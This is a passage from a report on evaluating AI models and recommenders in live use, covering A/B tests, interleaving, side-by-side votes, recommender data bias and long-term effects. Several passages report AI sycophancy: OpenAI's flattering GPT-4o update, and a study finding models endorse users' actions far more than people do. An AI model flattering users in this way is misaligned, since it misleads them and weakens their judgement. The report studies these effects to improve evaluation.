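Leaving p-values unadjusted is the more cautious choice for guardrail metrics, because a false alarm delays a good model, whereas a stricter threshold lets more harmful ones through. A developer could reasonably adjust the p-values for claimed benefits but not those for possible harms. That becomes harder as the number of metrics grows. *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev et al., 2017) reports that most Microsoft teams compute hundreds of metrics for a test. Two hundred unrelated metrics would raise about 10 false alarms per test, and a team that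 sees that many every time may learn to ignore them.

### Roblox, RedNote and Kuaishou

Three other companies published A/B tests of language models in 2026, in less detail.

| Product | Traffic share per group | Duration | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox game search | 10% | 4 days | games played from search +0.34% |
| RedNote AI search | 10% | same period for all groups | answers read +1.03%, repeated searches −2.81% |
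| Kuaishou advertising | 5% | 7 days | impressions +2.6%, ad spending +5.2%, estimated revenue +9.6% |

*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a small language model that interprets search queries on Roblox, a games platform. The model first ran for a week as a shadow test. It answered half of all requests in under 200 milliseconds and 99% in under 400, and no request failed. Roblox then let it do only one of its jobs, adding search queries that might find more suitable games, and left the rest of the search system unchanged. Limiting a new model's tasks is another way to limit harm, besides limiting its share of traffic.

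In the A/B test that followed, people started 0.34% more games from search that they then played for longer than a set minimum time. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the test lasted four days, so it didn't cover a full week of play.

RedNote is a Chinese social media app whose search feature uses a language model to write answers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, compared a new model with the one in production. Users who got the new model were more likely to spend time reading the answers and less likely to search again. The team also tracked a "bad case rate", which it says remained minimal. Of the measures used in the three tests, this rate is the closest to a measure of accuracy. But when bad answers are rare, only a very large test can show that they haven't become more common.

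Treating repeated searches as a bad sign avoids a mistake Microsoft made with Bing, where the team rewarded more searching rather than users finding what they wanted. According to a first-hand account published by Optimizely (2018), usage metrics rose while users grew more frustrated and still switched to Google. The team later aimed to reduce the number of queries per session.

From 3 to 10 September, Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, tested a model that chooses adverts for local services. *ONELATENT* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports only commercial results, which were good enough for the company to extend the model to all traffic. These results don't show whether the people who saw the adverts were better off.

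An older test at Microsoft shows the risk of measuring only advertising revenue. The marketing team for MSN's home page wanted to add three shopping offers and expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues describe a 12-day test on 5% of US users, in which clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. The lost clicks were worth more than the expected advertising revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

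### Usage and benefit

None of these tests measured directly whether users ended up better off. The Copilot team measured how much of the suggested code programmers still had after five minutes, but a programmer can keep a faulty line for years. Usage can be even more misleading for a chatbot, because people may like a wrong answer or return for flattery. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, looked good in an A/B test. Tests that last a week or two also can't detect effects that build up over months.

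The Copilot team sent a survey to about 200 of the most active users who had the new model in an internal test, and 25 replied. Three had noticed an improvement and 22 had noticed no difference. The respondents knew they were taking part in a test and had to compare that week's suggestions with their memory of earlier ones.

A developer could add a measure of accuracy to an A/B test fairly cheaply, because random assignment has already made the groups comparable. Suppose 5% of the control's answers contain a serious mistake. If experts grade answers from 10,000 randomly chosen users in each group, one answer per user, they can detect a change of about 0.9 percentage points with the usual 80% power. This could show that a popular new model makes noticeably more mistakes, though it wouldn't reveal rare dangers. For a medical product, the developer could compare patients' health in the two groups,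 which would be better evidence of benefit than the number of messages they sent.

### Unpublished failures and untested portfolios

Companies mostly publish the tests that worked. The papers on Roblox, RedNote and Kuaishou each report a success. If one test in ten succeeds, three tests picked at random would all succeed only once in a thousand times, and even at Microsoft's rate of one in three, only once in 27. More likely, teams write papers about models that did well. Such papers can't show how often a new model helps, and they probably exaggerate how much it helps, because lucky results are more likely to be published. They also leave out the people who used the variants that failed. The Copilot report is more informative because it includes failed candidates, although it too appeared only after the project had succeeded.

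These tests also provide little direct evidence about serving several models at once. The Copilot team compared each candidate with the production system in a separate test at a different time, so the results don't rank the candidates. Suppose the measured difference between each of two candidates and its own control has a margin of error of 9 points either way. The difference between the two candidates then has a margin of about 13 points, even if nothing else changed between the tests. Serving both candidates at the same time, with groups of the same size, would have reduced that margin to 9 points.

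The team came closest to a portfolio when it tested editor settings. It served four configurations of the same model at once, one with all three new features and three that each lacked one of them. Two of the features clearly increased the number of suggestions people accepted, and the third made no measurable difference. If the team had released all three features to everyone, it couldn't have separated their effects.

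But testing candidates one after another also let the team learn from its mistakes. Faults in early candidates led to new training data, better benchmarks and the 19 test cases. The first stage took 173 runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 14 candidates. The second took only 35 runs and 10 candidates, partly because it started with the model from the first stage. Even so, if the team had built all 24 candidates at the start and served them together, many would probably have had the same faults.

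## Comparisons within one user: interleaving and side-by-side answers

A/B tests need many users partly because people differ so much. At Airbnb, the home-rental company, collecting enough data for a test takes weeks, because guests travel about twice a year, may search for days before they book, and usually change their behaviour only slightly when they get a new search ranker. Airbnb can score a ranker on old search logs in an hour or two, but those scores are too inaccurate to choose which rankers to A/B test.

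Airbnb therefore uses interleaving as a step between the two, so that each person chooses from one list that mixes both rankers' results.

### Picking teams

The most common method works like two captains picking teams. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the current ranker, C, returns listings a, b, c, d, e in that order, and the new ranker, T, returns b, c, a, f, g. A coin flip decides that C picks first for this search.

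1. C's top listing is a and T's is b. Both go on the merged list, with a on C's team and b on T's.
2. The best remaining listing for both rankers is c. It goes on the list but joins neither team.
3. C's next choice is d. T's would be a, but the list already has it, so T picks f. Both go on the list, each on its own ranker's team.

The guest sees a, b, c, d, f. Booking a or d is a win for C, and booking b or f is a win for T. Booking c counts for neither, because the rankers agreed on it. If T had won the coin flip, the guest would have seen b, a, c, f, d. Each ranker gets the higher place in half of all searches, so someone who clicks at random favours neither. Airbnb then counts how many users gave C more wins and how many gave T more.

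Crediting a booking to a ranker is harder than crediting a click. *Beyond A/B Test*, a post by Zhang, Du and colleagues on Airbnb's engineering blog, describes a guest who clicks the same listing in three searches before booking it. The listing was on one ranker's team for the first click and on the other's for the next two, so the winner depends on whether the first or the last click counts. Airbnb tried several rules on past experiments and chose as its main measure the one that agreed best with A/B tests.

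### From Joachims to team draft

*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) explains why a search engine should compare two rankings directly. An earlier project had tried three ranking methods on a university search engine. People judged the methods clearly different in quality, but the average position of clicked links was almost the same for all three, between 6.0 and 6.3. Users click the most promising links they can see, even when the whole list is poor, so clicks are better evidence of which result is preferable than of how good any result is.

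He built a search engine that mixed two rankings and gave it to about 20 researchers and students in Dortmund. One ranking came from a program trained on the group's earlier clicks, and the other came from Google or another baseline. In the 88 queries that compared the program with Google, users clicked more of the program's links in 29 and more of Google's in 13. The rest were ties or had no clicks. If the queries were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, but they weren't really independent because so few people made them.

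His mixing method, now called balanced interleaving, can unfairly favour one ranker when one list is a slightly shifted copy of the other. Suppose one ranker orders four results a, b, c, d and the other b, c, d, a. The second places three of the four higher, so it gets credit for three quarters of random clicks. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims avoided this in 2008 with the team-draft method, which puts every result on one ranker's team and flips a coin in each round to decide which ranker picks first. Both teams are then equally likely to get any place, so random clicks favour neither. Airbnb's later version flips the coin only once per search and leaves a result without a team when both rankers pick it in the same round.

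Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues (2012) studied interleaving with data from two major commercial search engines in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation*. Zhang and colleagues point out that the paper didn't discuss whether interleaving and A/B tests reach the same conclusions. A company needs to know this before it relies on interleaving.

Team draft can also fail to identify the better ranker. If c is the only useful result in the shifted lists, the second ranker is better because it puts c one place higher, but both versions of team draft rate the two rankers as equal on average. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2017), in *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees*, count this as a failure because a sound method should always be expected to find a clear winner. Airbnb's researchers reply that moving a listing by one place hardly matters.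 Over 30 experiments, they found that a related measure's correlation with A/B tests rose from 0.64 to 0.66 when it ignored shifts of up to two places instead of one, but this difference is too small to settle the question.

### Why it needs fewer people

Interleaving compares each person with themselves. *How DoorDash is pushing experimentation boundaries with interleaving designs* (Knapik and Sajin, 2024) gives the example of hunger, which strongly affects how people use a food delivery app. In an A/B test, one group may happen to be hungrier than the other. With interleaving, the same hungry person chooses among restaurants from both rankers.

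Suppose each person's results under the two rankers have a correlation of ρ. An A/B test then needs

2 / (1 − ρ)

times as many people as a test in which everyone tries both. With no correlation, the ratio is 2, because each person supplies two measurements instead of one. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 20. To reach a ratio of 50 this way, the correlation would have to be 0.96, which seems too high for something as erratic as booking a holiday or ordering dinner, so there must be other sources of efficiency.

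One reason interleaving can be more accurate than A/B testing is that the two rankers compete for the same clicks. Iizuka, Morita and Kato (2023) work out when this helps in *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons*. In their model, users click on an item if they look at it and find it relevant. If the chance of looking doesn't depend on how good the items are, interleaving and A/B testing are equally likely to pick the wrong ranker. If users tend to leave once they find something good, interleaving is more accurate.

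Suppose 50% of one ranker's items are relevant, compared with 40% of the other's, and almost all users leave after the first relevant item. In an A/B test, users in both groups find something, click on it and leave, so the two click rates are nearly the same. In a mixed list, the better ranker's items often satisfy the user first, so the weaker ranker loses clicks it would have received on its own. With one of the settings Iizuka and colleagues use for how readily users leave, the gap in click rates is about 41 times as large in the mixed list as in the A/B test. If users are much less likely to leave, it is only 1.4 times as large.

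The model treats every search as independent, so it leaves out lasting differences between people. Interleaving could therefore have an advantage in practice even where the model shows none.

The remaining gain comes from ignoring uninformative data. If two rankers produce the same first four results, a click on any of those four doesn't help show which ranker is better. An A/B test counts these clicks anyway, and they add noise.

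### Results at Airbnb, Amazon and DoorDash

Zhang and colleagues compared 29 interleaving tests at Airbnb with A/B tests of the same or slightly changed rankers. The two methods pointed in the same direction 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Interleaving needed about one fiftieth of the traffic.

Guessing would almost never produce that much agreement. Complete agreement isn't realistic, because many rankers have tiny effects and the A/B tests themselves will sometimes get the direction wrong. But with only 29 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The sample is also selective, because Airbnb generally sends a ranker to an A/B test only if it does well in interleaving. The comparison therefore can't show how many good rankers interleaving rejected.

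One experiment compared the two methods on a deliberately bad ranker, which moved a random listing from the top 300 to first place. The A/B test took weeks to show that this ranker reduced bookings. Interleaving detected the problem with one day's data. According to Zhang and colleagues, interleaving needed 0.5% of the A/B test's running time and 4% of its traffic.

Amazon reports similar gains. In *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022) corrected the flaw in the balanced method. They found the corrected method 60 times as sensitive as A/B testing across 10 experiments, and its results correlated highly with those of the A/B tests. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* covers 75 more experiments in shopping search.

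DoorDash reported the largest gains in sensitivity. In five experiments, each on less than 5% of traffic, interleaving was on average about 67 times as sensitive as an A/B test. The average rose to about 384 times after the company removed cases where the rankers agreed or the user took no action. Its engineers were so surprised that they ran extra tests with identical rankers to look for a bug. The gain was about half as large for clicks as for completed orders.

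These gains matter for safety as well as speed because fewer people see the new ranker's results. If an A/B test needs a million people, half a million of them get the new ranker's full results. An interleaving test that is 50 times as sensitive would need 20,000 people, and where the rankers differ, about half of the results they see would come from the new one. DoorDash used to test changes on more than half of its traffic for two to six weeks. It now aims to expose 1 or 2% of traffic and recommends a strict cap of 2 to 5% for each interleaving experiment.

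However, a very sensitive test can find differences that hardly matter. In one DoorDash example, a new ranker cut orders by about 33% in the cases where the two rankers competed, but those cases were so rare that the effect on all orders was less than 0.0027%. A developer has to estimate the effect on the whole product before deciding whether a difference matters.

### More than two rankers

Multileaving extends interleaving to several rankers, so one click can provide evidence about many pairs of them. In the team-draft version, the rankers take turns in random order, and each adds its best remaining result to the list. Oosterhuis and de Rijke developed a more sensitive method that compares pairs of results. They prove that it favours a clear winner and never places a result higher than every ranker would, but they tested it only in simulations.

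Each added ranker leaves fewer places in the list for the others, which limits a method that otherwise seems ideal for a developer with three candidates. With ten results and five rankers, each ranker fills only two places. DoorDash's software also discards a whole round if any two rankers select the same item, so adding similar rankers leaves less usable data.

### When the better ranker loses

Interleaving's clearest failure at Airbnb involved a ranker with a second goal besides bookings. It started with the listings guests were most likely to book, then moved some to serve the second goal in a way meant to keep bookings level. Bookings did stay level in the A/B test, but the ranker appeared to do serious damage in the interleaving test. The mixed list put its choices next to more attractive ones from the control ranker, and guests picked those.

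Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements between interleaving and A/B tests arose because one ranker's results were meant to work together as a set, and mixing them with another ranker's results broke up the set. A ranker that shows a variety of homes has the same problem, since half of a varied list may not be varied.

Knapik and Sajin use job offers to explain the effect of contrast. Almost anyone offered both a $50,000 salary and a $100,000 salary will take the higher one, but many would accept $50,000 if it were the only offer. Direct comparison can therefore greatly exaggerate how much a difference will matter to people who see only one version.

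Interleaving also hides delays. Suppose a new ranker gives better results but takes 40% longer. The merged list can't appear until both rankers have finished, so users wait equally long for both sets of results. The new ranker wins on relevance, and its slowness doesn't count against it. To detect such delays, DoorDash runs an ordinary A/B test that compares app performance between the interleaved group and a random group kept outside the interleaving test.

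A more basic limit is that no user stays on one variant. If one ranker gradually makes people trust the app less, the developer can't tell which one is responsible, because users see both in every list. DoorDash therefore promotes successful rankers to an A/B test to measure long-term effects. It also advises engineers to combine several changes that won in interleaving before running the A/B test, because the test may not detect one small gain. If the combined version then does badly, the team won't immediately know which change to remove.

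Removing inactive users has a similar drawback. Someone who isn't hungry and someone who gives up because every restaurant looks bad both leave without ordering. An A/B test can detect that more people give up under one ranker, but an interleaving test that drops everyone who doesn't order can't.

Interleaving is also no more efficient at finding rare harms that people don't notice when they choose. If a ranker shows a fraudulent listing to one user in 100,000, a test with 20,000 people will most likely produce no cases.

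### Running both and showing one

Airbnb addresses the problem of broken sets with counterfactual evaluation. It assigns each guest to one ranker, as in an A/B test, but runs both rankers for every search and keeps the other ranker's list hidden. When the guest books a listing, the software checks where the hidden list placed that listing.

If the visible ranker placed it more than two positions higher, that ranker earns

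gain = 1 − γ^(gap − 2)

where the gap is the difference in position and γ describes how quickly guests lose interest further down the list. Suppose a guest books the third listing, which the hidden list had in tenth place. The gap is 7, and with γ = 0.9 the gain is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. A gap of two or less earns nothing. Airbnb then compares the average gains in the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues compared several measures of this kind with A/B tests, using 30 experiments. The table adds the earlier interleaving result.

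| Method | Correlation with A/B tests | Gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | 0.60 | about 50 times |
| Gain measure | 0.66 | about 100 times |
| Wins minus losses | 0.58 | 23 times |
| Airbnb's combined main measure | 0.65 | 15 times |

With so few experiments, the correlations are too close to rank the methods. The practical advantage is that guests always see one ranker's complete list. Zhang and colleagues report that later experiments on similar re-rankers avoided the bias that had distorted interleaving results.

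The method can credit the wrong ranker when rankers respond to what a guest has just done. Suppose the new ranker learns quickly from clicks and the old one doesn't. A guest who is shown the old ranker's results finds a good listing and clicks on it. The new ranker's hidden list then moves that listing to the top, so the new ranker gets credit for a listing that the old one found. The formula also assumes that guests lose interest at a fixed rate, and the team hopes to replace this assumption with estimates from the experiment.

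Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, generalizes the idea of ignoring requests where the variants agree. Suppose two chatbot configurations give the same answer to 90% of requests, and the developer wants to detect a 0.1-point fall in a 10% rate of bad marks. An ordinary test with one request per user needs 1.44 million users per group. But the whole effect comes from the 10% of requests where the answers differ, and among those the rate falls by 1 percentage point. By the usual formula, detecting that fall takes 14,400 such requests per group, which requires 144,000 users per group.

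Jeunen's estimator weights each result by how differently the two systems would have acted. He proves that it is unbiased and never noisier than a simple comparison of averages, though he tested it only in simulations. It needs the probability of each action under both systems, which takes a lot of compute and is numerically unstable for a long chatbot answer. Two models also rarely write the same long answer word for word, and if their possible answers don't overlap, the method is equivalent to an ordinary A/B test. It is more promising for configurations that share a model and differ only in when they search the web or refuse a request.

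### Comparing two chatbot answers

A developer can interleave lists from two models, such as the sources under an answer or the products a shopping assistant recommends, but not their written answers. If a reply about medicine alternated sentences from two models, it might recommend a drug in one line and warn against it in the next.

Developers instead use side-by-side comparisons, in which a user sees both answers and picks one. This keeps much of the statistical advantage, because the same person judges both models on the same request. With about 4,900 votes, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 52% of the time instead of 50%. The developer should randomise which answer appears first, and occasionally show two answers from the same model to check that users don't favour one position.

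Chatbot Arena collects such votes on a website that people visit to compare models. Copilot Arena, a research project separate from GitHub Copilot, collects them while programmers work. Its code editor add-on offers two completions from different models, and the programmer accepts the one they prefer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had served over 4.5 million suggestions from 10 models and collected more than 11,000 votes.

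That is about one vote for every 400 suggestions. Programmers ignore most code suggestions, so a low rate is normal, but votes are recorded only when at least one completion was good enough to accept. They therefore can't show how often a model interrupts someone with useless code. GitHub Copilot's staff had to find that fault by trying candidate models themselves. If the votes were spread evenly, each model would take part in about 2,200 comparisons, and its overall win rate would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to separate good models from bad ones, but not to rank models that are nearly equal.

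The models ranked differently in Copilot Arena than in existing evaluations. Chi and colleagues suggest that this may be because programmers' tasks in their own editors differ from the tasks researchers put in benchmarks. Preferences varied considerably with the type of task but were fairly consistent across programming languages. A developer should therefore collect votes inside its own product where it can.

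Side-by-side comparisons have the same problems with delay and contrast as interleaving. If the developer shows both answers only when the slower one is ready, speed doesn't affect the vote. An answer worded with uncertainty may satisfy a user who reads it alone but lose to a confident answer beside it, much as Airbnb's re-ranker lost to more attractive listings. Once the user picks an answer, the conversation continues from it, so only the first vote is a clean comparison of two models.

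Comparisons also take users more time, since reading two long answers takes about twice as long as reading one. People who volunteer to do this may not be typical users. A developer can reduce the burden by asking only occasionally, but that doesn't make the volunteers more representative.

### Length, style and flattery

A vote records which answer someone liked when they read it, which may not be the answer that helped them more. Longer answers tend to win. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), an analysis by Chatbot Arena's organisers, found that length affected votes much more than headings, bold text or lists did.

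In 2025, a customised version of Llama 4 that Meta had entered in Chatbot Arena reached second place. That April, TechCrunch reported that the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so this isn't a controlled experiment. But a developer who chose Llama 4 because of the first ranking would have expected far too much of the public version.

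Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives, people rated flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Each participant saw only one kind of answer, so contrast can't explain the result, and an A/B test that used ratings would have favoured the flattering model too. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had already shown that this can happen in a real product.

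Other evidence suggests that human judges are less easily fooled than automated ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but positively with the scores of an AI model trained to predict those preferences (0.36). A developer who replaces users' votes with an AI judge to save time may therefore make the problem worse.

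Developers can partly correct for style. A common model of votes gives each chatbot a strength s and adds a term for length:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + β × (difference in length)

Suppose model A wins 55% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.20, and its answers are usually longer. If the votes indicate that the extra length alone adds 0.20 to the log-odds, the two models are equally strong apart from length. The developer can estimate β because each model's answers vary in length from one request to the next.

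This correction can remove credit for useful content as well as for padding, since an answer may be longer because it includes a warning that the other lacks. Correcting for flattery is much harder, because software can count words but can only estimate whether praise is deserved.

Experts can check users' votes in subjects where answers are right or wrong. Suppose they grade 1,000 pairs of answers and find 200 in which exactly one answer contains a serious mistake. If users picked the mistaken answer in 90 of those, their votes are only slightly better than a coin flip at avoiding serious mistakes, and the developer shouldn't use them to choose a model for that subject.

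## Recommender systems: shared data, slow effects and engagement

Video apps, shops and social networks use recommender systems to choose what each person sees, and they keep retraining those systems on what people click, watch and buy. Companies have compared recommenders in parallel for many years. Their experience shows that even a test with random assignment and millions of users can mislead while the variants are still learning from users or users are still adapting to the variants.

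### Variants that learn from each other

Suppose a video app compares two recommenders. The cautious one shows only videos that have already done well, and 50% of its recommendations satisfy the viewer. The exploring one uses a tenth of its recommendations to try new videos, and only 30% of those satisfy the viewer. But it finds hits that raise the success rate of its other recommendations to 55%. If it served everyone, 52.5% of its recommendations would satisfy the viewer, 2.5 points more than the cautious one.

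Now the company gives each recommender half of the users and retrains both every night on pooled logs. The cautious recommender starts showing the new hits too, and its success rate rises to 55%. The test then shows the exploring recommender as 2.5 points behind. If the company trusts this result and releases the cautious one to everybody, the discoveries stop and the success rate gradually falls back towards 50%.

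Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this form of interference symbiosis bias. In the simplest version of their model, each variant's data helps both variants equally, and then

difference after full release = difference when both use the same data + difference in the value of the data each collects

A test with pooled logs measures only the first term on the right. In the video example, the first term is −2.5 points and the second term is +5.

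The bias doesn't always change the winner. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, studied pairs of bandit algorithms that learn from a common log. The test still ranks the two correctly if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, but the ranking reverses if it is worse because it explores too little. They prove the reversal for the greedy algorithm, whose expected regret grows in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone. When it shares data with epsilon-greedy or UCB, its regret stays below a fixed limit however long the test runs, because it learns from exploration done on the other algorithm's users.

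Li, Wang and Wang also propose a warning sign. If overall results get worse as the company gives more traffic to the apparent winner, the test has probably picked the wrong variant. The warning may come late, though, because if a small group of exploring users is enough to find the hits, overall satisfaction won't fall until almost nobody is exploring.

### How large the bias is

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items and tested four recommenders in pairs. In the worst cases, a recommender's measured take-up rate (how often users chose an item) was nearly ten times as high with shared data as it would have been if that recommender had served everyone. One of the four picked items at random and another was given every user's tastes, so some pairs were more unequal than any that a company would test. The exaggeration often shrank as a recommender served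 more of the users, which suggests that it had been relying on data from its rival's exploration. A new variant with 1% of traffic would learn almost entirely from the control's users.

They also looked for the bias in a real recommender with millions of users. The company had assigned whole countries to the variants, with 25% in the test, and the new variant recommended more recently published content. In the control countries, viewing of recent content rose most where people's tastes overlapped most with those in the treated countries. This is consistent with data from the treated countries influencing recommendations elsewhere, but it is a correlation between countries. They don't estimate how far the bias distorted the test's result.

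In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the distortion directly at Dable, an advertising company. For two days, a new bidding model handled all of one advertiser's traffic on one exchange and learned only from its own results, so it served as the reference. For the next two days, it split the traffic equally with the old model to produce mixed logs. The team then trained copies of the new model on different parts of those logs and ran them beside the reference for three days, giving each version 20% of the traffic. The table shows four of the five versions.

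| Training data | Cost per click | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: its own logs from all traffic | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Pooled logs | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Only its own logs from the split | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Pooled logs, without auctions where the old model had bid more | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |

With pooled logs, the new model appeared to cost advertisers half as much per click as it did when it had served everyone. Separating the logs hardly helped, perhaps because it left too little data. However, the intervals overlap, and the test was very small, covering one advertiser over three days. In the team's simulation, where the right answer was known, separate logs reduced the distortion to about an eighth. It fell slightly further when the team added back the roughly one-fifth of the old model's logs in which both models would have picked the same advert.

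### Separate data and its cost

One remedy is to train each variant only on data from its own users. But if the new variant gets 1% of 10 million users, it learns from 100,000 people while the control learns from 9.9 million, so the new variant could lose for lack of data. Brennan and colleagues describe a fix in which the company also runs a second copy of the control, trained only on its own 1% of users. The company then compares the two small groups and leaves everyone else out. Both small variants are weaker than they would be at full scale, and if the shortage of data hurts one more than the other, the comparison is still biased.

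Keeping the data separate also requires the company to train and store another model for every variant in every test. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the pooled data but weights each record by how likely it was to come from each variant. This method had less bias and variance than other methods in simulations. Brennan and colleagues object that those probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

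Even with separate data, a small test may underrate a new recommender, because a few users can't make a video popular or persuade creators to change what they make. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, report two cases from their work at Roblox. A new thumbnail format made no significant difference in tests but appeared to help after launch, possibly because creators had redesigned their images to suit it. Changes to the ranking algorithm also showed larger gains after launch than before. The paper gives no effect sizes, and drift could explain some of the later gains.

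A chatbot whose weights stay fixed during a test avoids most of this problem, because one group's conversations can't change the other group's model until the developer retrains it. The bias returns if the developer updates the variants on pooled feedback between the stages of a phased release, or uses a router that learns from every request. Memory stored for a single user doesn't pass data between groups in the same way, but it can still favour the control, because the old model wrote any memories that exist when the test starts.

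For such products, pooling data is also a safety risk. If one of three variants wins approval by flattering people, and the developer retrains all three on the pooled ratings, the other two may learn to flatter as well. Withdrawing the first variant then doesn't remove the fault. If the data is kept separate, the developer can discard the bad variant and its logs. A sequential release avoids leaks between variants, but each model still passes its faults to its successor through the training data, and there is no clean control to reveal them.

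### What exploration is worth

Ordinary A/B tests tend to show the drawbacks of exploration and miss its benefits. Users in the exploring group immediately see more unproven videos, while any hits this uncovers become available to both groups. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem on one of the largest short-video platforms by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users would see only a random 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users would see only a different 5%. Only one group's recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos.

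They counted how many videos succeeded after the special promotion ended. Over three months, the exploring group had 48% more videos with at least 10,000 positive responses and 54% more with at least 10 million, so exploration found big hits as well as minor ones. The gap between the groups also widened, because creators whose videos were in the exploring group produced more successful videos.

The evidence that users benefit is less direct. In another experiment, the company hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. But hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so the result doesn't show how much new videos help. A six-week test of a recommender based on Thompson sampling is more convincing. The recommender increased the number of satisfied daily users, and people responded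 positively to 1.25% more topics. It handled only 0.3% of traffic and could hardly have enlarged the catalogue, so the gain probably came from showing people things they hadn't known they would like. Both experiments measured satisfaction using predicted rather than actual survey answers.

The short-term loss from exploration can be small. In *Online Matching*, a 2023 paper on a bandit system for recommendations, 6% of users explored a tenth of a catalogue of roughly ten million fresh videos, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) modelled a platform and found that planned exploration could treat new creators more fairly without much loss to users. Measuring the benefit to creators is harder, and *PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes Pinterest's system for promoting new content, leaves creators' long-term gains to future work.

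The benefit to creators carries over to a chatbot only where it recommends products or web pages. A developer with several models can still use exploration to judge them fairly. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes how Netflix uses exploration data to separate the appeal of a title from how well the recommender promoted it. Similarly, if a router sends one model all the hard questions, that model will look poor until the developer sends it some questions at random.

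### Effects that take months

Google found that people who see many poor search adverts gradually stop looking at adverts at all, an effect the company calls ads blindness. Good adverts have the opposite effect.

Suppose a change raises the number of advert clicks from 10 to 12 per 100 searches, but users slowly become 25% less likely to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, found that such learning roughly follows an exponential curve,

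change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where L is the final change and τ sets the speed. With L at 25% and τ at 30 days, clicks stand at 10.9 after two weeks, so the change still looks like a success. After three months they are down to 9.1, below where they started.

Running the A/B test for longer wasn't enough to isolate the effect of learning, because the immediate effect of an advert change varies with the season and with other updates, and this variation can be larger than the learning effect. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a period after the test in which both groups got the same adverts. Any remaining difference between the groups had to come from what people had learned during the test.

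That method produces no result until the test is over, so they added a third group, made up of different people each day, who saw the new adverts that day and the old ones on almost all other days. Comparing this group with people who had seen the new adverts for months showed the learning as it happened. A typical study lasted about three months. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes LinkedIn's own experiments on how members' behaviour changes over time with different adverts.

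The results led Google to cut the number of adverts in mobile search by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Short tests might have supported showing more adverts. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and O'Brien report that the quality of the adverts people had seen or clicked drove the learning, and they used this to predict long-term effects from short-term measures.

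Users don't react so strongly everywhere. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the adverts increased time on the platform by only 6%. Google's result concerned willingness to click rather than time spent, so the two findings don't conflict, but they show that a company can't infer the size of a slow effect from another company's product.

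### Long-term holdouts

A company can also watch for slow effects with a long-term holdout, a random group that stays on the old version after everyone else has switched to the new one. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a group of users out of all of them to measure the changes' combined effect over time. Researchers used one such group to study how adverts affected users over nine years.

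A holdout also corrects for changes that tested well by chance. If a chatbot developer releases ten changes that each appeared to cut bad answers by 1%, the holdout may show that together they cut them by only 4%. It can't show which changes failed. People in the holdout also miss any real improvements, so the developer should give them urgent safety fixes, even though this makes the comparison slightly less clean.

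Chatbot users also learn from a model's answers, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can make a better model look worse. Two models each write a usable email for 90% of routine requests, but the new model's emails are more often excellent. On difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. People who get an excellent email trust the model with a difficult request next, while people who get a merely usable one make another routine request. The new model's success rate on the second request is therefore 72%, compared with 83% for the old one, even though the new model is at least as good at both kinds of request.

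The opposite can also happen. If people learned from the old model not to ask for help with spreadsheets, a new model that is good at spreadsheets will show little benefit until they try again. A model's score could also rise if it steers people towards easy requests. This comes from theory rather than field results, but developers can check for it with little effort by reporting success separately for each type of task and how the mix of tasks changed in each group.

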